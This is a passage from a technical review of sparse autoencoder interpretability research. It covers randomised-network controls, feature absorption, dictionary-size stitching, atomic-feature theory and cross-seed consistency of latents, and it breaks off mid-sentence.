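They trained TopK SAEs on residual stream activations from 100 million tokens of text. Each dictionary had 64 times as many latents as the stream has dimensions, with 32 active at a time. They scored 100 latents from each SAE. For each latent, a language model wrote an explanation of the texts that activate it, then used that explanation to judge whether the marked tokens in a set of passages activate it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

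For the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlap, while the control is near chance. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one, which fits the result of Bricken and colleagues. Heap and colleagues plot these comparisons as curves and give exact scores only for individual examples. Two latents from the first layer of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model scored 0.961 and 0.970, and two from the same layer of the control scored 0.503 and 0.497. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for the trained and randomised versions. The results held when the experimenters repeated some runs with a billion tokens or different dictionary sizes.

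Only one of the standard measures depends on the later layers. It is how much worse the network predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations. A random network predicts text badly either way, so this measure could not contribute to the comparison.

How can an SAE find interpretable latents in a random network? One possible explanation is that the structure comes from the text. If an embedding is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

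$$Wx = (WD)z,$$

which has the same sparse code in a different dictionary. Random networks may also create sparse structure of their own. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that a small random network made even Gaussian noise look sparser. They do not say which explanation matters more for the transformers.

The latents did differ in how many tokens they responded to. Many of those from randomised models responded to a single word, such as "trainers" or "small". Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of a latent's activation over tokens, which is low when one token accounts for nearly all the activation. In the trained model, entropy rose in the later layers. Among the published examples, it was 0.009 and 0.050 for two first-layer latents and 0.639 and 0.434 for two in layer 20. It did not rise in this way in the randomised models. Only the trained model had latents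 that responded to many different tokens and whose explanations still predicted their activity well.

In the current version of their paper, published at a 2026 conference, Heap and colleagues claim only that high average scores do not show that an SAE has found learned computations. They do not deny that SAEs capture something from trained models that random models lack. In a forum discussion of the work, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter called the results valid but thought the scoring method partly explained them. The kind of data probably matters too. Heap and colleagues cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found in 2024 that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

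Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and instead randomised part of the SAE, fixing either its directions or its patterns of activity at random values. These partly random SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on predicting a known concept from a few latents (0.69 against 0.72), and on changing the network's behaviour by editing latents (0.73 against 0.72). On artificial data with known features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. So an SAE can do well on the usual tests, including one based on interventions, without learning the right directions.

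### Does the mismatch matter?

Several readers thought the post's examples were good but its title too strong. An author replied that the title says "may be" because the argument is not conclusive. The most detailed reply was about the two examples in which the SAE divides things differently from the network. If an SAE finds "red square" and "red circle" where the network uses "red", it may be describing the same computation at another level. The effects of the two latents on later layers add up to the effect of "red", because every red thing in this example is a square or a circle. On this view, the network has no human concepts, and the researcher's task is to translate its computation into human terms.

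The post's author answered that the same defence would work for individual neurons. Their values describe the activations with no error, and every feature of the model is some combination of them, yet nobody thinks that a list of neuron values explains a network. The whole purpose of a decomposition is to find which combinations the network uses, so a method that leaves this to later analysis has failed. The commenter replied that knowing which concepts a network represents, but not how it organises them, is very different from not knowing the concepts at all. An SAE that identified the concepts would already be very useful.

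This seems right for someone who only wants to know whether a network represents "red". For someone who wants to know how the network computes, whether it is right depends on whether the latents can be regrouped. The latents for combinations of colour and shape can be, at least for familiar objects. Suppose red circles never occurred in the data, so the SAE has no latent for them. The network would still read the colour and shape of a red circle correctly. The SAE could build that activation only as red square plus blue circle *minus* blue square, and a standard SAE cannot use negative coefficients. In the text-position example, regrouping fails even on familiar data, because no combination of whole latents separates position 1 from position 2.

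### What downstream information would resolve

Everyone in the exchange agreed that the later layers contain useful information. Apollo Research's definition of activation space interpretability excludes methods that use this information, so part of the disagreement was about terminology. But the four counterexamples differ in how much extra information is needed to resolve them.

For a single function such as $x^2$, the later layers determine which direction the network uses. In the three-unit version, the gradient of the output, which gives the effect of a small change in each activation, is $(1, 2, 2)$ for every input. As one commenter pointed out, applying PCA to the gradients instead of the activations therefore recovers the right direction. This is much harder with 80,000 overlapping functions, and one of the post's authors doubted that existing methods solve it.

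Effects on the output would also help determine which text positions need separate latents. If the network behaves differently at positions 1 and 2, the dictionary should separate them, and if it behaves the same from 51 to 69, one latent is enough for that range. End-to-end SAEs are trained to preserve the network's output, which favors making these distinctions.

The unused curve is a harder case because both $x$ and $y$ affect the output. If the later layers ignored the part of the activation where the curve appears, a method that looked at effects on the output could ignore it too. A reader pointed out that, even for a layer that only rotates the plane, a transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, would still divide the curve into segments. The authors agreed. To discover that the network treats $x$ and $y$ separately, we would have to read the weights or change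 $x$ while holding $y$ fixed. Changing $x$ alone moves the input off the curve, so it tests the network on a case that never occurs in the data.

For colour and shape, both dictionaries reproduce every activation exactly and lead to the same output, so preserving the output is not enough to choose between them. The number of connections to the later units favours the separate features, which need four instead of eight. Apollo Research therefore suggests penalising connections between features in different layers, or decomposing the weights directly.

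## Do larger dictionaries find the same features?

Anyone who trains an SAE has to choose the number of latents, and the network doesn't specify it. The choice would matter less if the network had a canonical feature set (a unique and complete list of features that cannot be divided further) and SAEs found it. A dictionary that was too small would then contain only part of the list, and enlarging it would add missing features while keeping the earlier ones. Once the list was complete, any extra latents would stay unused.

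Researchers can check whether larger dictionaries find the same features without knowing the true features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports tests on a toy network with 64 hidden neurons, trained on three small parity tasks. The dictionaries ranged from half the layer's width to 16 times that width. Even in this simple case, the result depended on the strength of the L1 penalty, which favours sparse codes during training. The number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew, as hoped, when the penalty was 0.1 or somewhat more, but the number kept growing at every size when the penalty was 0.01.

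### Splitting and absorption

In language models, larger dictionaries often replace one latent from a smaller dictionary with several narrower ones, which Bricken and colleagues described in 2023 as feature splitting. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) recount an example from that work in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. A latent in a small dictionary responded to base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three latents in its place, one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for passages that encode ASCII text.

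Splitting does little harm if the narrow latents together cover what the broad one covered, because a researcher can regroup them. For example, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, in which one latent responded to tokens beginning with a lower-case "l" and another to those beginning with a capital "L".

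They also found a less benign form, which they named feature absorption. A latent in an SAE for layer 3 of the same model seemed to detect tokens that begin with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of cases it detects, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not activate on "short", and a different latent, which responds to variants of that word, activated instead.

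Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe to find the direction that indicates an initial S. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). But this latent was about five times as active on "short" as the main S latent was on other tokens, so it added about as much of the S direction as the main latent did on those tokens. Setting it to zero reduced the model's preference for answering "S" far more than zeroing any other latent did. The effect disappeared when they first removed the part of the latent that lay along the probe's direction.

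An SAE would do this because of the sparsity penalty. Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $c$ the direction for "short", where $p$ and $c$ are perpendicular and have length 1, and suppose each feature has strength 1 when active. The word "short" then produces the activation $p + c$.

| Dictionary | Latents active on "short" | L1 penalty on "short" | L1 penalty on other S words |
|---|---|---|---|
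| $p$ and $c$ | 2 | $2\lambda$ | $\lambda$ |
| $p$ and $(p + c)/\sqrt 2$ | 1 | $1.41\lambda$ | $\lambda$ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, so the one with absorption has the lower loss. A very simple encoder can produce the absorption. If the S latent's encoder direction is $p - c$, its activation is 1 on other S words and 0 on "short".

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the argument with four artificial features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, broader feature, the SAE merged their directions in one latent, and the latent for the broader feature turned off whenever the narrower one was present. The SAE had as many latents as there were features, so a shortage of latents cannot have been the cause.

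They then found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested. It was more common in dictionaries of about 65,000 latents than in those of about 16,000, and when codes were sparser. The measured rates are probably too low, because a case is counted only if the broad latent does not activate at all and a single other latent dominates.

### Stitching one dictionary into another

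Leask and colleagues asked how much of a larger dictionary is new and how much refines a smaller one. They trained eight SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. They also used two published SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

Leask and colleagues' method, SAE stitching, works because an SAE's output is a sum of contributions from its latents. A researcher can therefore add one latent from the larger SAE to the smaller SAE and measure the reconstruction error again. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented this information and now adds it twice. They call this kind a reconstruction latent, and it has to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

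Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so they classified latents by direction. A latent in the larger SAE counted as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 for GPT-2 or 0.4 for Gemma. They chose these thresholds after looking at how a latent's similarity predicted the effect of adding it on its own.

By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary were novel compared with the smallest. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. Most of the difference seems to come from size, since 94% of latents had a counterpart when both SAEs were the same size.

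Novel latents show that the smaller dictionary is incomplete, but someone who believes in a canonical feature set would expect them. If doubling the dictionary from 768 to 1,536 latents only added features, 768 latents would be new. Only 657 were. The other 879 resembled latents in the smaller dictionary, which has only 768, so at least 111 of them must have shared a counterpart with another latent.

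To see how the reconstruction latents relate to the smaller dictionary, Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents above the threshold and swapped each linked group as a unit. By adding novel latents and then swapping groups, they could turn the 768-latent SAE into the 1,536-latent one, and so on up to 12,288. The swaps usually made the codes sparser. (The main text reports that they also improved reconstruction on average, but an appendix caption says that they generally made it worse.)

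In some groups, one latent had split into two narrower ones. In others, a single latent from the larger SAE resembled several from the smaller one, such as a "blue square" latent that resembles both "blue" and "square". A larger dictionary can therefore divide or combine the features of a smaller one, as well as add new ones.

### Latents made of other latents

If the latents of a large SAE are combinations, it should be possible to split them into their components. A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on activations. Leask and colleagues trained one on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and reconstructed each direction from about four of them.

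The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. As a test, GPT-4o-mini read descriptions of the meta-latents active for one latent and tried to pick that latent's description out of five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

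The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. They conclude that many latents in large SAEs are compositions of latents in smaller SAEs.

The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. That is far above chance, since the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain about 5% of another random direction in a space of 768 dimensions. Some of the remaining 45% may be specific to each latent. The experiment is good evidence that the Einstein latent contains a "scientist" component, but it does not show that the network lacks a separate feature for Einstein, because 2,304 meta-latents are too few to give each of 49,152 latents its own.

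Leask and colleagues conclude that training larger SAEs is unlikely to produce a canonical feature set, and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. They leave open whether canonical units exist. They studied only two language models and none of the largest SAEs, and the SAEs' reconstruction error was still falling at 98,304 latents.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a fixed list of features could exist even though SAEs of different sizes disagree. They assume that every activation has the form

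$$f(x) = A\,z(x),$$

where $A$ contains $M$ directions and $z(x)$ has at most $K$ non-zero entries, none of them negative. They call these directions and their strengths atoms. As in the classical uniqueness results, no sparse combination of directions may come close to cancelling out.

Hillar and Sommer compared dictionaries of equal size and sparsity. Theorem 1 of Peng and colleagues covers a wider range of rivals. Suppose another dictionary, with $m$ directions and at most $k$ active at a time, also reproduces every activation exactly. It must be the same dictionary, apart from order, if any of these conditions holds:

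- $m = M$ and $k = K$,
- $k < K$, or
- $m < M$ and $k < 2K$.

So no other dictionary with exact reconstruction can have sparser codes, and a smaller one needs at least twice as many active latents as the true dictionary. The theorem does not rule out larger dictionaries with equally sparse codes, the simplest being the true dictionary plus an unused direction.

The theorem requires $z$ to be "rich", which excludes the coloured shapes. They would otherwise be a counterexample, because the dictionary of combinations has sparser codes. If every blue square has the same strength of "blue" and of "square", all blue squares lie on one line, and a single latent can represent them. If the two strengths vary independently, blue squares fill part of a plane, and one latent is not enough.

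Richness also requires every set of $K$ features to occur together somewhere. With 131,072 features and 128 active at a time, there are about $10^{439}$ such sets, and many combine features that make no sense together, so the condition is an idealisation.

Theorem 2, the recovery principle, is closer to practice. It allows the SAE to have too few latents and to reconstruct activations only approximately. Sort the atoms from most to least common, and let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active. A dictionary of size $m$ approximately recovers every atom for which

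$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j,$$

where $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. The sum measures how often the atoms beyond the $m$ most common ones occur. When the dictionary grows, the sum shrinks, so the list of guaranteed atoms becomes longer without losing any members. This is the behaviour we would expect if SAEs were finding a canonical feature set.

The theorem assumes that the strengths vary, that each atom occurs a fair share of the time without any particular other atom, and that the SAE allows the correct number of active latents. Its guarantee is also weak. If the frequency of the $j$-th atom falls in proportion to $1/j^2$, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary size $m$, so a dictionary 32 times larger is guaranteed to recover fewer than six times as many. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of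 the atoms than the theorem guarantees.

A parent feature such as "starts with S" needs separate treatment, because "short" never occurs without it. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) finds that dictionary learning reliably recovers features if switching one off doesn't change the range of values the others can take. These two features don't meet that condition, because switching off "starts with S" forces "short" off too.

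Theorem 3 of Peng and colleagues nevertheless promises that a large enough SAE will have latents that match when the parent and each of its children are active. To see what this depends on, write absorption as a change of variables:

$$z_p\, p + z_c\, c = (z_p - z_c)\, p + z_c\,(p + c).$$

If the parent and child always have equal strength, the first coefficient on the right is zero on every "short", so the parent's latent is inactive there. If the child is sometimes stronger than its parent, that coefficient would have to be negative in those cases, which a standard SAE cannot output. Theorem 3 assumes that such cases occur. In the artificial data of Chanin and colleagues, every feature had strength 1, so nothing prevented absorption. Their training loss also penalized each extra active latent, whereas the theorem fixes the number allowed and does not favor using fewer.

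### Tests from 512 to 131,072 latents

Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on two embedding models, Nemotron and one from Google's Gemini family. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector so that a search engine, for example, can compare texts. They trained the SAEs on about 90 million texts, mostly questions, answers and passages from reference works, and used nine dictionary sizes, each double the one before.

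Peng and colleagues' main measure of persistence pairs latents one to one and requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 72.6% of directions for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Comparing when and how strongly latents were active instead gave 59.7% and 66.4%. Larger SAEs had about as many common latents as smaller ones, plus a longer tail of rare ones, so their latents were not simply narrower.

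They also trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on different collections of text, some of which included Wikipedia-based datasets. Any two of these dictionaries shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. The figure for PCA was usually near 1% and never above 15%.

In the third test, Peng and colleagues took three hierarchies of known parent and child labels (the opening letters of words, places and biological species) and looked for the latent that best matched each label. Average scores at every level of each hierarchy were highest at 65,536 or 131,072 latents. Some parent labels' scores fell as the dictionary grew and later recovered. For the Gemini model, the table gives, for each opening, the share of inputs on which the broad "a" latent was active.

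| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

In the middle dictionary, separate latents had taken over most of "ab", "ap" and "as". Its "ab" direction was roughly 0.85 times the "ab" direction plus 0.36 times the "a" direction of the largest dictionary, the pattern that absorption produces. The largest dictionary had a broad latent and narrow ones for all four openings.

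Peng and colleagues compare these mixed directions to molecules that break into atoms when the SAE has enough capacity. But their two largest SAEs also allowed 128 latents to be active at a time, while those with up to 4,096 latents allowed only 32. When smaller SAEs also allowed 128, the dip disappeared. The parent's return is therefore not clear evidence that size helps, and Peng and colleagues themselves suggest that overly strict sparsity may be the main cause of splitting.

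### Do the two results conflict?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the direction of the comparison. Leask and colleagues measure how many of a larger dictionary's latents are new, while Peng and colleagues measure how many of a smaller dictionary's latents reappear in a larger one. If 72.6% of 4,096 latents reappear in a dictionary of 131,072, those roughly 2,970 latents make up about 2% of it. A large dictionary can therefore retain most of a small one's latents and still consist almost entirely of others.

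The matching rules can also overstate persistence. A "blue square" latent that points halfway between "blue" and "square" has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with each, just above the threshold of 0.7, so the parent "blue" could count as persistent when only the combination is left. Comparing activity is safer in this case, because the correlation between "blue" and "blue square" is only 0.5 if three colours and three shapes are equally common.

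Absorption can also make a comparison of directions misleading. The "a" latents of the 512- and 2,048-latent dictionaries both point mostly along the same "a" direction. The published coefficients imply a similarity of about 0.84 if the remaining parts of the two directions are unrelated. The two latents would therefore count as a match, even though the "a" latent is active on 96% of "ab" words in the smaller dictionary and 24% in the larger one.

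A more substantial difference is the number of active latents. The SAEs of Leask and colleagues had between 35 and 44 active latents on average, at every size. *Sparse but Wrong* suggests that this is too few. One of its toy models had 50 known features, of which 11 occurred at a time on average. When only 5 latents could be active, a trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of an SAE with exactly the right directions. Mixing into each latent some of the features that tend to occur with its own lets the SAE reconstruct part of what 5 correct latents would miss. Training therefore moves the SAE away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

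For real models, the correct number of active latents is unknown. *Sparse but Wrong* estimates it from the decoder. When latents mix several features, their directions overlap more, so the average similarity between latents should be lowest near the correct number. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, this method gave about 200 active latents for one type of SAE and 250 to 300 for another. The two Gemma SAEs that Leask and colleagues stitched together come from the same layer and had about 42. Their evidence for composed latents may therefore partly reflect a sparsity setting that forces latents to mix features, though they worked mostly on GPT-2 and the estimate is for Gemma.

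The estimate is uncertain. *Sparse but Wrong* recommends the measure mainly for ruling out settings that are clearly too low, because some of the measure's curves are nearly flat over a wide range. Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest first-letter latents in Gemma with only 25 to 50 active latents in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. They warn against treating these values as optimal, since the best setting differed from letter to letter. A single setting may therefore be too low for some features and too high for others.

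The models also differ. A token's activation in the middle of GPT-2 may not have the same structure as a vector that summarises a whole text, and Peng and colleagues suggest residual streams as a natural next test. Repeating the stitching experiment on Gemma with about 200 active latents would help separate the effect of sparsity from that of the model.

On present evidence, both groups are right about the SAEs they trained. Common latents often reappear in much larger dictionaries, more often than the early reports of splitting suggested. But about 30% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries lacked a match in at least one larger dictionary, and there is no evidence that the list of features is complete at 131,072 latents. The two groups disagree about what would happen with still larger dictionaries and better-chosen sparsity. The theorems of Peng and colleagues predict convergence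 only if atoms exist, and whether they exist is disputed.

### Persistence and the network

Even if the common latents persisted at every dictionary size, that alone would not make them internal variables. The first 100 principal components of a set of activations are the same whether a researcher computes 100 or 1,000, yet the leading component was the wrong direction for the layer that approximates $x^2$.

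The comparison across training texts is more demanding, and PCA fails it. An SAE direction that appears whether or not the training texts include Wikipedia is unlikely to be an accident of one dataset. But all the texts were written language, and the same network processed them, so a stable direction could still reflect a regularity of language that the network does not use. Peng and colleagues also matched latents between their two embedding models. About 11,000 latents in the largest Gemini dictionary, or 8%, had a counterpart in the Nemotron dictionary with a correlation of at least 0.7. They suggest that different models may share a common set of atoms. Similar texts may instead produce similar patterns in any network that preserves enough information about them. Heap and colleagues' randomised networks would be a useful control, because latents that persisted equally well in those networks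 could not be evidence of learned computation.

Using embedding models also limits what these tests can establish. Peng and colleagues decomposed the model's final output vector, which no later layer uses, so its features cannot be internal variables. Their results describe the structure of a representation, but not how the network computed it.

The experiment on "short" is more informative about the network's computation, although it used only one dictionary. The S direction still affected the model's answer when the S latent was inactive, so the network relied on the broad feature, and the SAE had split that feature between two latents. Chanin and colleagues could tell only because they changed the activation and observed the output, which comparing dictionary sizes does not involve.

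## Do separately trained dictionaries find the same features?

SAE training starts from random weights. If the activations determine a single best dictionary and training finds it, the starting weights should not matter. The most direct test of statistical identifiability is to train two SAEs on the same activations, in the same order and with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, and then compare their dictionaries. Researchers can do this without knowing the true features.

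Published results range from 30% of features shared to an average similarity of 0.80. Whether these results conflict depends on how researchers compare two dictionaries.

### Scoring one pair of dictionaries

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 17 in one SAE may correspond to latent 4,002 in another. Comparing two SAEs requires first pairing their latents, usually by the cosine similarity of their directions.

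Suppose dictionaries A and B have five latents each, and A1 and A2 have the same directions as B1 and B2. A3 and A4 are perpendicular latents for "blue" and "square", while B3 is a single "blue square" latent halfway between them. A5 is somewhat similar to B4, and B5 resembles nothing in A.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 ("blue square") | B4 | B5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
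| A3 ("blue") | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| A4 ("square") | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| A5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

The simplest measure takes each latent's best match and counts the matches of at least 0.7. Four of A's five latents (80%) pass. "Blue" and "square" both count, although they have the same best match in B. If we start from B instead, only three latents pass.

A stricter approach allows each latent only one partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Only one of "blue" and "square" can be paired with B3. If "blue" gets B3, "square" is left with B5, and three of the five pairs (60%) reach 0.7.

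Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, use the same kind of pairing but average the similarities instead of counting those above a threshold:

$$\frac{1}{m}\,\max_{\pi}\,\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left| a_i \cdot b_{\pi(i)} \right|.$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are directions of length 1, and $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. They call this a mean correlation coefficient, though it compares directions rather than activity. For A and B it is $(1 + 1 + 0.71 + 0.6 + 0)/5 = 0.66$.

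All these measures compare only the decoder directions and ignore the encoder, which determines when each latent is active. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, pair the latents twice, once by decoder and once by encoder. A latent counts as shared only if it gets the same partner both times and both similarities are at least 0.7. Suppose the encoder similarities equal those in the table, except that the similarity between A2 and B2 is 0.5. Then only A1 and "blue" are shared, and the score is 40%.

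*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) defines three measures: the average best match, the share of latents with a best match above 0.7, and the strict share. This is good practice, because none of them can be converted into another. If the mean similarity is 0.80, for instance, the share of pairs above 0.7 can be anywhere from about a third to 100%. It is about a third if that many pairs are identical and the rest fall just short of 0.7, and 100% if every pair has a similarity of 0.80.

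### Two runs, two verdicts

Paulo and Belrose first trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens of text. The similarities formed two clusters. Some latents had a close counterpart in the other SAE, while others, which they call orphans, were paired with an almost unrelated one. By the strict rule, these SAEs shared 42% of their latents, and two SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on a feedforward layer of the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

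Training with more seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The orphans were harder to interpret on average, but many had good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where the feature was active. Its assigned partner, with a similarity of 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words. Anyone who trained only the second SAE might have missed the first feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

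They attribute the disagreement to the loss function, which has many local optima where training can settle, so the runs may differ even if there is a unique best dictionary. Longer training increased the overlap, as this explanation would suggest, but larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced it.

Song and colleagues are more optimistic. With TopK SAEs of 16,384 latents, trained on 500 million tokens' worth of activations from the middle of Pythia-160M, they reached a mean similarity of 0.80. They chose the settings that gave the highest agreement from the range they tried, so the figure shows what is attainable rather than typical. Agreement also depended on how often latents were active. The rarest, active at most about twice per million tokens, had an average similarity of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most common.

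Song and colleagues also asked a language model to rate how well the explanations of paired latents matched, on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with a similarity above 0.58 scored 8.28 on average, while those in the lowest band, around 0.1, scored 1.71. About 83% of the pairs were in the top band. In this case at least, similar directions usually had similar meanings.

Their artificial data show that two runs can learn different latents even when both find the true features. With 80 true features and 160 latents, the latents that best matched the features had an average similarity of 0.95 with them, but the similarity between runs was only 0.77 because the surplus latents were different approximate copies in each run. With 80 latents for 800 features, too few to represent them all, the two figures were 0.75 and 0.60. A middling similarity between runs can therefore occur when a dictionary is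 too large or too small.

Song and colleagues propose using agreement between runs as a proxy for recovery of the true features, since the two rose and fell together in these tests on artificial activations. But they built those activations as sparse sums of fixed directions, and real activations may not have that structure.

### How often does a latent return?

Two SAEs are too few to tell whether a particular latent would return in most runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at a time. If $X_i$ of the other 95 SAEs contain a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to latent $i$, its reappearance rate is

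$$\hat p_i = \frac{X_i}{95}.$$

The average rate was about 0.75. Roughly 52% of the latents were stable, meaning they returned in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, returning in at most 5%. The other 38% fell in between.

Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The automatic explanations of unstable latents more often mentioned spelling, capitalisation or punctuation. For example, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones.

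To see how much the unstable latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues deleted latents from the SAE's reconstruction and ran the rest of GPT-2 on the result. They deleted four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to allow for the difference in how often the two kinds are active. Even so, deleting the unstable latents changed the reconstruction and the next-token predictions much less than deleting the stable ones.

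This is reassuring for someone who wants the main components of an activation, but less so for someone looking for a rare feature, because a latent that matters a great deal on one input in a million has almost no effect on an average.

With longer training, the share of unstable latents fell at first, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. So stopping too early cannot explain all the disagreement, though a run may also be stuck in a local optimum that more training does not help it escape.

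### How much data do matching features need?

The standard tests of an SAE can miss large differences between dictionaries. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. One set of SAEs was trained on Gemma-2-2B using BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that applies its limit to a whole batch of activations. In this set, the three smaller runs shared 2%, 17% and 29% of their latents with the reference by Paulo and Belrose's strict rule.

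Reconstruction converged much earlier: it was only slightly worse than the reference at 5 million activations and very close to it at 25 million. Scores for finding a known concept in a single latent also stayed near the reference, while scores on some other tests rose and fell without a clear trend. Two SAEs can therefore perform about equally well on several standard tests while sharing hardly any latents.

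Latents outside the 2% could still have counterparts. At 5 million activations, matching by encoder and matching by decoder already gave the same partner for 67% of latents, although the average decoder similarity was only 0.45. Ghosh and colleagues infer that recognisable counterparts emerge first and their directions converge later.

A simpler explanation may be that the runs shared a seed. Ghosh and colleagues publish three example pairs, and in two of them the latent has the same index number in both SAEs. In one of these two, the average similarity is below 0.2. Such matching index numbers would be very unlikely if the SAEs had different starting weights, so the runs probably did share a seed. Traces of the common starting point could then identify partners before the SAEs had learned much from the data. A shared seed would also make the strict shares hard to compare with results from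 different seeds.

Training length could also matter. Ghosh and colleagues say they kept the number of steps fixed, but they also say they used each selected activation once, in batches of 2,048. At one use each, 5 million activations would provide only about 2,400 steps, compared with 244,000 for the reference.

They also prove that, as the amount of data grows, an SAE trained on part of the data and one trained on all of it converge to the same dictionary. But the theorem assumes that the best dictionary is unique and that training finds it, and comparisons between seeds are meant to test these assumptions.

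### Comparing the figures

| Study | Difference between the SAEs | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Seed | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both similarities at least 0.7 | 42% (Pythia-160M), 30% (Llama 3 8B) |
| Song and colleagues | Seed | Mean decoder similarity of one-to-one pairs | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Seed | Chance of a decoder match of at least 0.7 in another run | About 0.75 |
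| Ghosh and colleagues | Amount of data | Same rule as Paulo and Belrose | 2% to 29% |

The 0.80 is an average similarity and the 30% is a share of latents, so the two numbers are compatible. Whether one uses best matches or one-to-one pairs made a difference for A and B, but it matters little in real SAEs. Paulo and Belrose got almost the same share with either method, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two methods picked nearly identical sets of latents.

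The SAEs themselves differ more. The Llama dictionaries had eight times as many latents as those of Song and colleagues or Gerasimov and colleagues, and larger dictionaries generally agree less. Song and colleagues also chose their settings to favor agreement. Ghosh and colleagues compared runs trained on very little data with one trained on a hundred times as much.

All four results are compatible with a core of mostly common latents that returns in nearly every run and a tail of mostly rarer ones that does not. The size of the tail depends on the dictionary, the sparsity setting and the training. The researchers disagree more about what the tail means. Paulo and Belrose see it as evidence that SAEs do not uncover a universal list of features, whereas Song and colleagues see it as a problem that better methods can reduce.

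### Similar directions with different effects

Even a latent that counts as shared may not do the same thing in both SAEs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. The experiment removed one latent's contribution from a layer and recorded the change $\delta$ in the model's output. It then removed the contribution of the latent's partner from another seed instead and recorded the change $\delta'$. The pair passed if

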